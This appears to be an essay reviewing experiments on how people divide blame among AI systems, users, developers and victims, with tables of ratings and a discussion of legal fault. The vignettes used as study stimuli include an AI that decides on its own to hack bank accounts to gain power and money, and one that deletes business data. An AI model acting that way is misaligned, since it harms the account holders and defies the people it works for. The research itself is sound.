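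*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States judged a theft from bank accounts. The experiments varied whether the human user or the AI system chose to commit the theft, and which of them carried it out. Participants rated how much each was to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. The averages below come from two of the experiments.

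| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek power and money, and hacks | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When only the human or only the AI system chose the crime, participants mostly blamed the one that chose it. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI system is less free than a human to refuse an order.

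Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention two other experiments with opposite results. In one, by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes. In the other, people blamed automated drivers more. How much people blame a machine evidently depends a good deal on the scenario they read.

These results don't show whether the machines deserved the blame. Stuart and Kneer accept this, but reply that blame is a social practice, and that even a mistaken habit of blaming machines would matter morally and legally if it became widespread. That is a good reason to study the habit, but machines would not be responsible just because many people blamed them, any more than pigs were responsible because people put them on trial.

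People's judgements may also depend on things that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user who had only asked for money an average blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the story mentioned a single AI system. The user had done the same thing in both stories, so it is hard to see how both ratings could be right. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were recruited for separate experiments, and those who read about two components were on average about eight years older.

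### Whether blame moves away from people

The fall from 87 to 50 in the table doesn't show that blaming machines lets people escape blame, because someone who only asks for money has done less wrong than someone who orders a theft and should be blamed less. The fall from 50 to 28 is more worrying, because only the description of the machine had changed. Carro and Lagnado also mention a 2024 study by Joo, in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

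But people who blame an AI don't necessarily overlook the company that developed it. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had ignored the results of safety tests or hadn't run any, participants treated it as a major cause of the theft. They rated the user as less responsible than before, but their rating of the AI hardly changed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly what happens when people can no longer blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and gave each two of four stories, in which an AI system had, for example, deleted business data or helped someone fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the user and the AI itself. They were then told that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

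Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They were not noticeably more likely than the others to think that the AI systems they used could plan or feel. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it hadn't been directly involved. Opponents of machine responsibility fear this result. But another participant said of a different story that if a machine can't be accountable, "then its creator should bear the burden".

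Three participants read about an author whose manuscript leaked after an editor used an AI system. They began by assigning the same percentages of blame but changed them in different ways, which shows where the AI's share can go.

| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the AI included | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
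| Another participant, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| A third participant, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

One gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another increased everyone's share in proportion. The third gave more to the author and the editor and less to the company, although nothing new had been learned about any of them.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the victim's or user's share of the blame rose noticeably in 71 of the 97 cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, or 73%. In many of these cases, the participant had just scaled up the remaining shares. The victim's or user's share rose by more than this scaling would produce in 26 of 95 cases, or 27%. They excluded the other two cases because the participants had given the AI all of the blame.

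This suggests that a rule against blaming the machine doesn't guarantee that the blame will go to the company. But it doesn't show how much blaming the machine protects the company. The shares had to add up to 100%, so assigning fault to the AI reduced the share left for everyone else. Blame outside an experiment has no fixed total. All participants also answered first with the AI included, which may have influenced their second answers. A better test would give only some participants, chosen at random, the option of blaming the AI, and let everyone rate the company on a separate scale.

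The participants were also judging legal fault, after some training in what that means, so their answers may not reflect how they would blame anyone outside a courtroom. In court, though, such a shift could cost a victim money. Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a company and a user have both been careless with generative AI, the victim should be able to recover all the compensation she is owed from either one. This would help if jurors moved the AI's share to a user who couldn't pay, but not if they moved it to the victim alone, as happened in 23 of the 97 cases.
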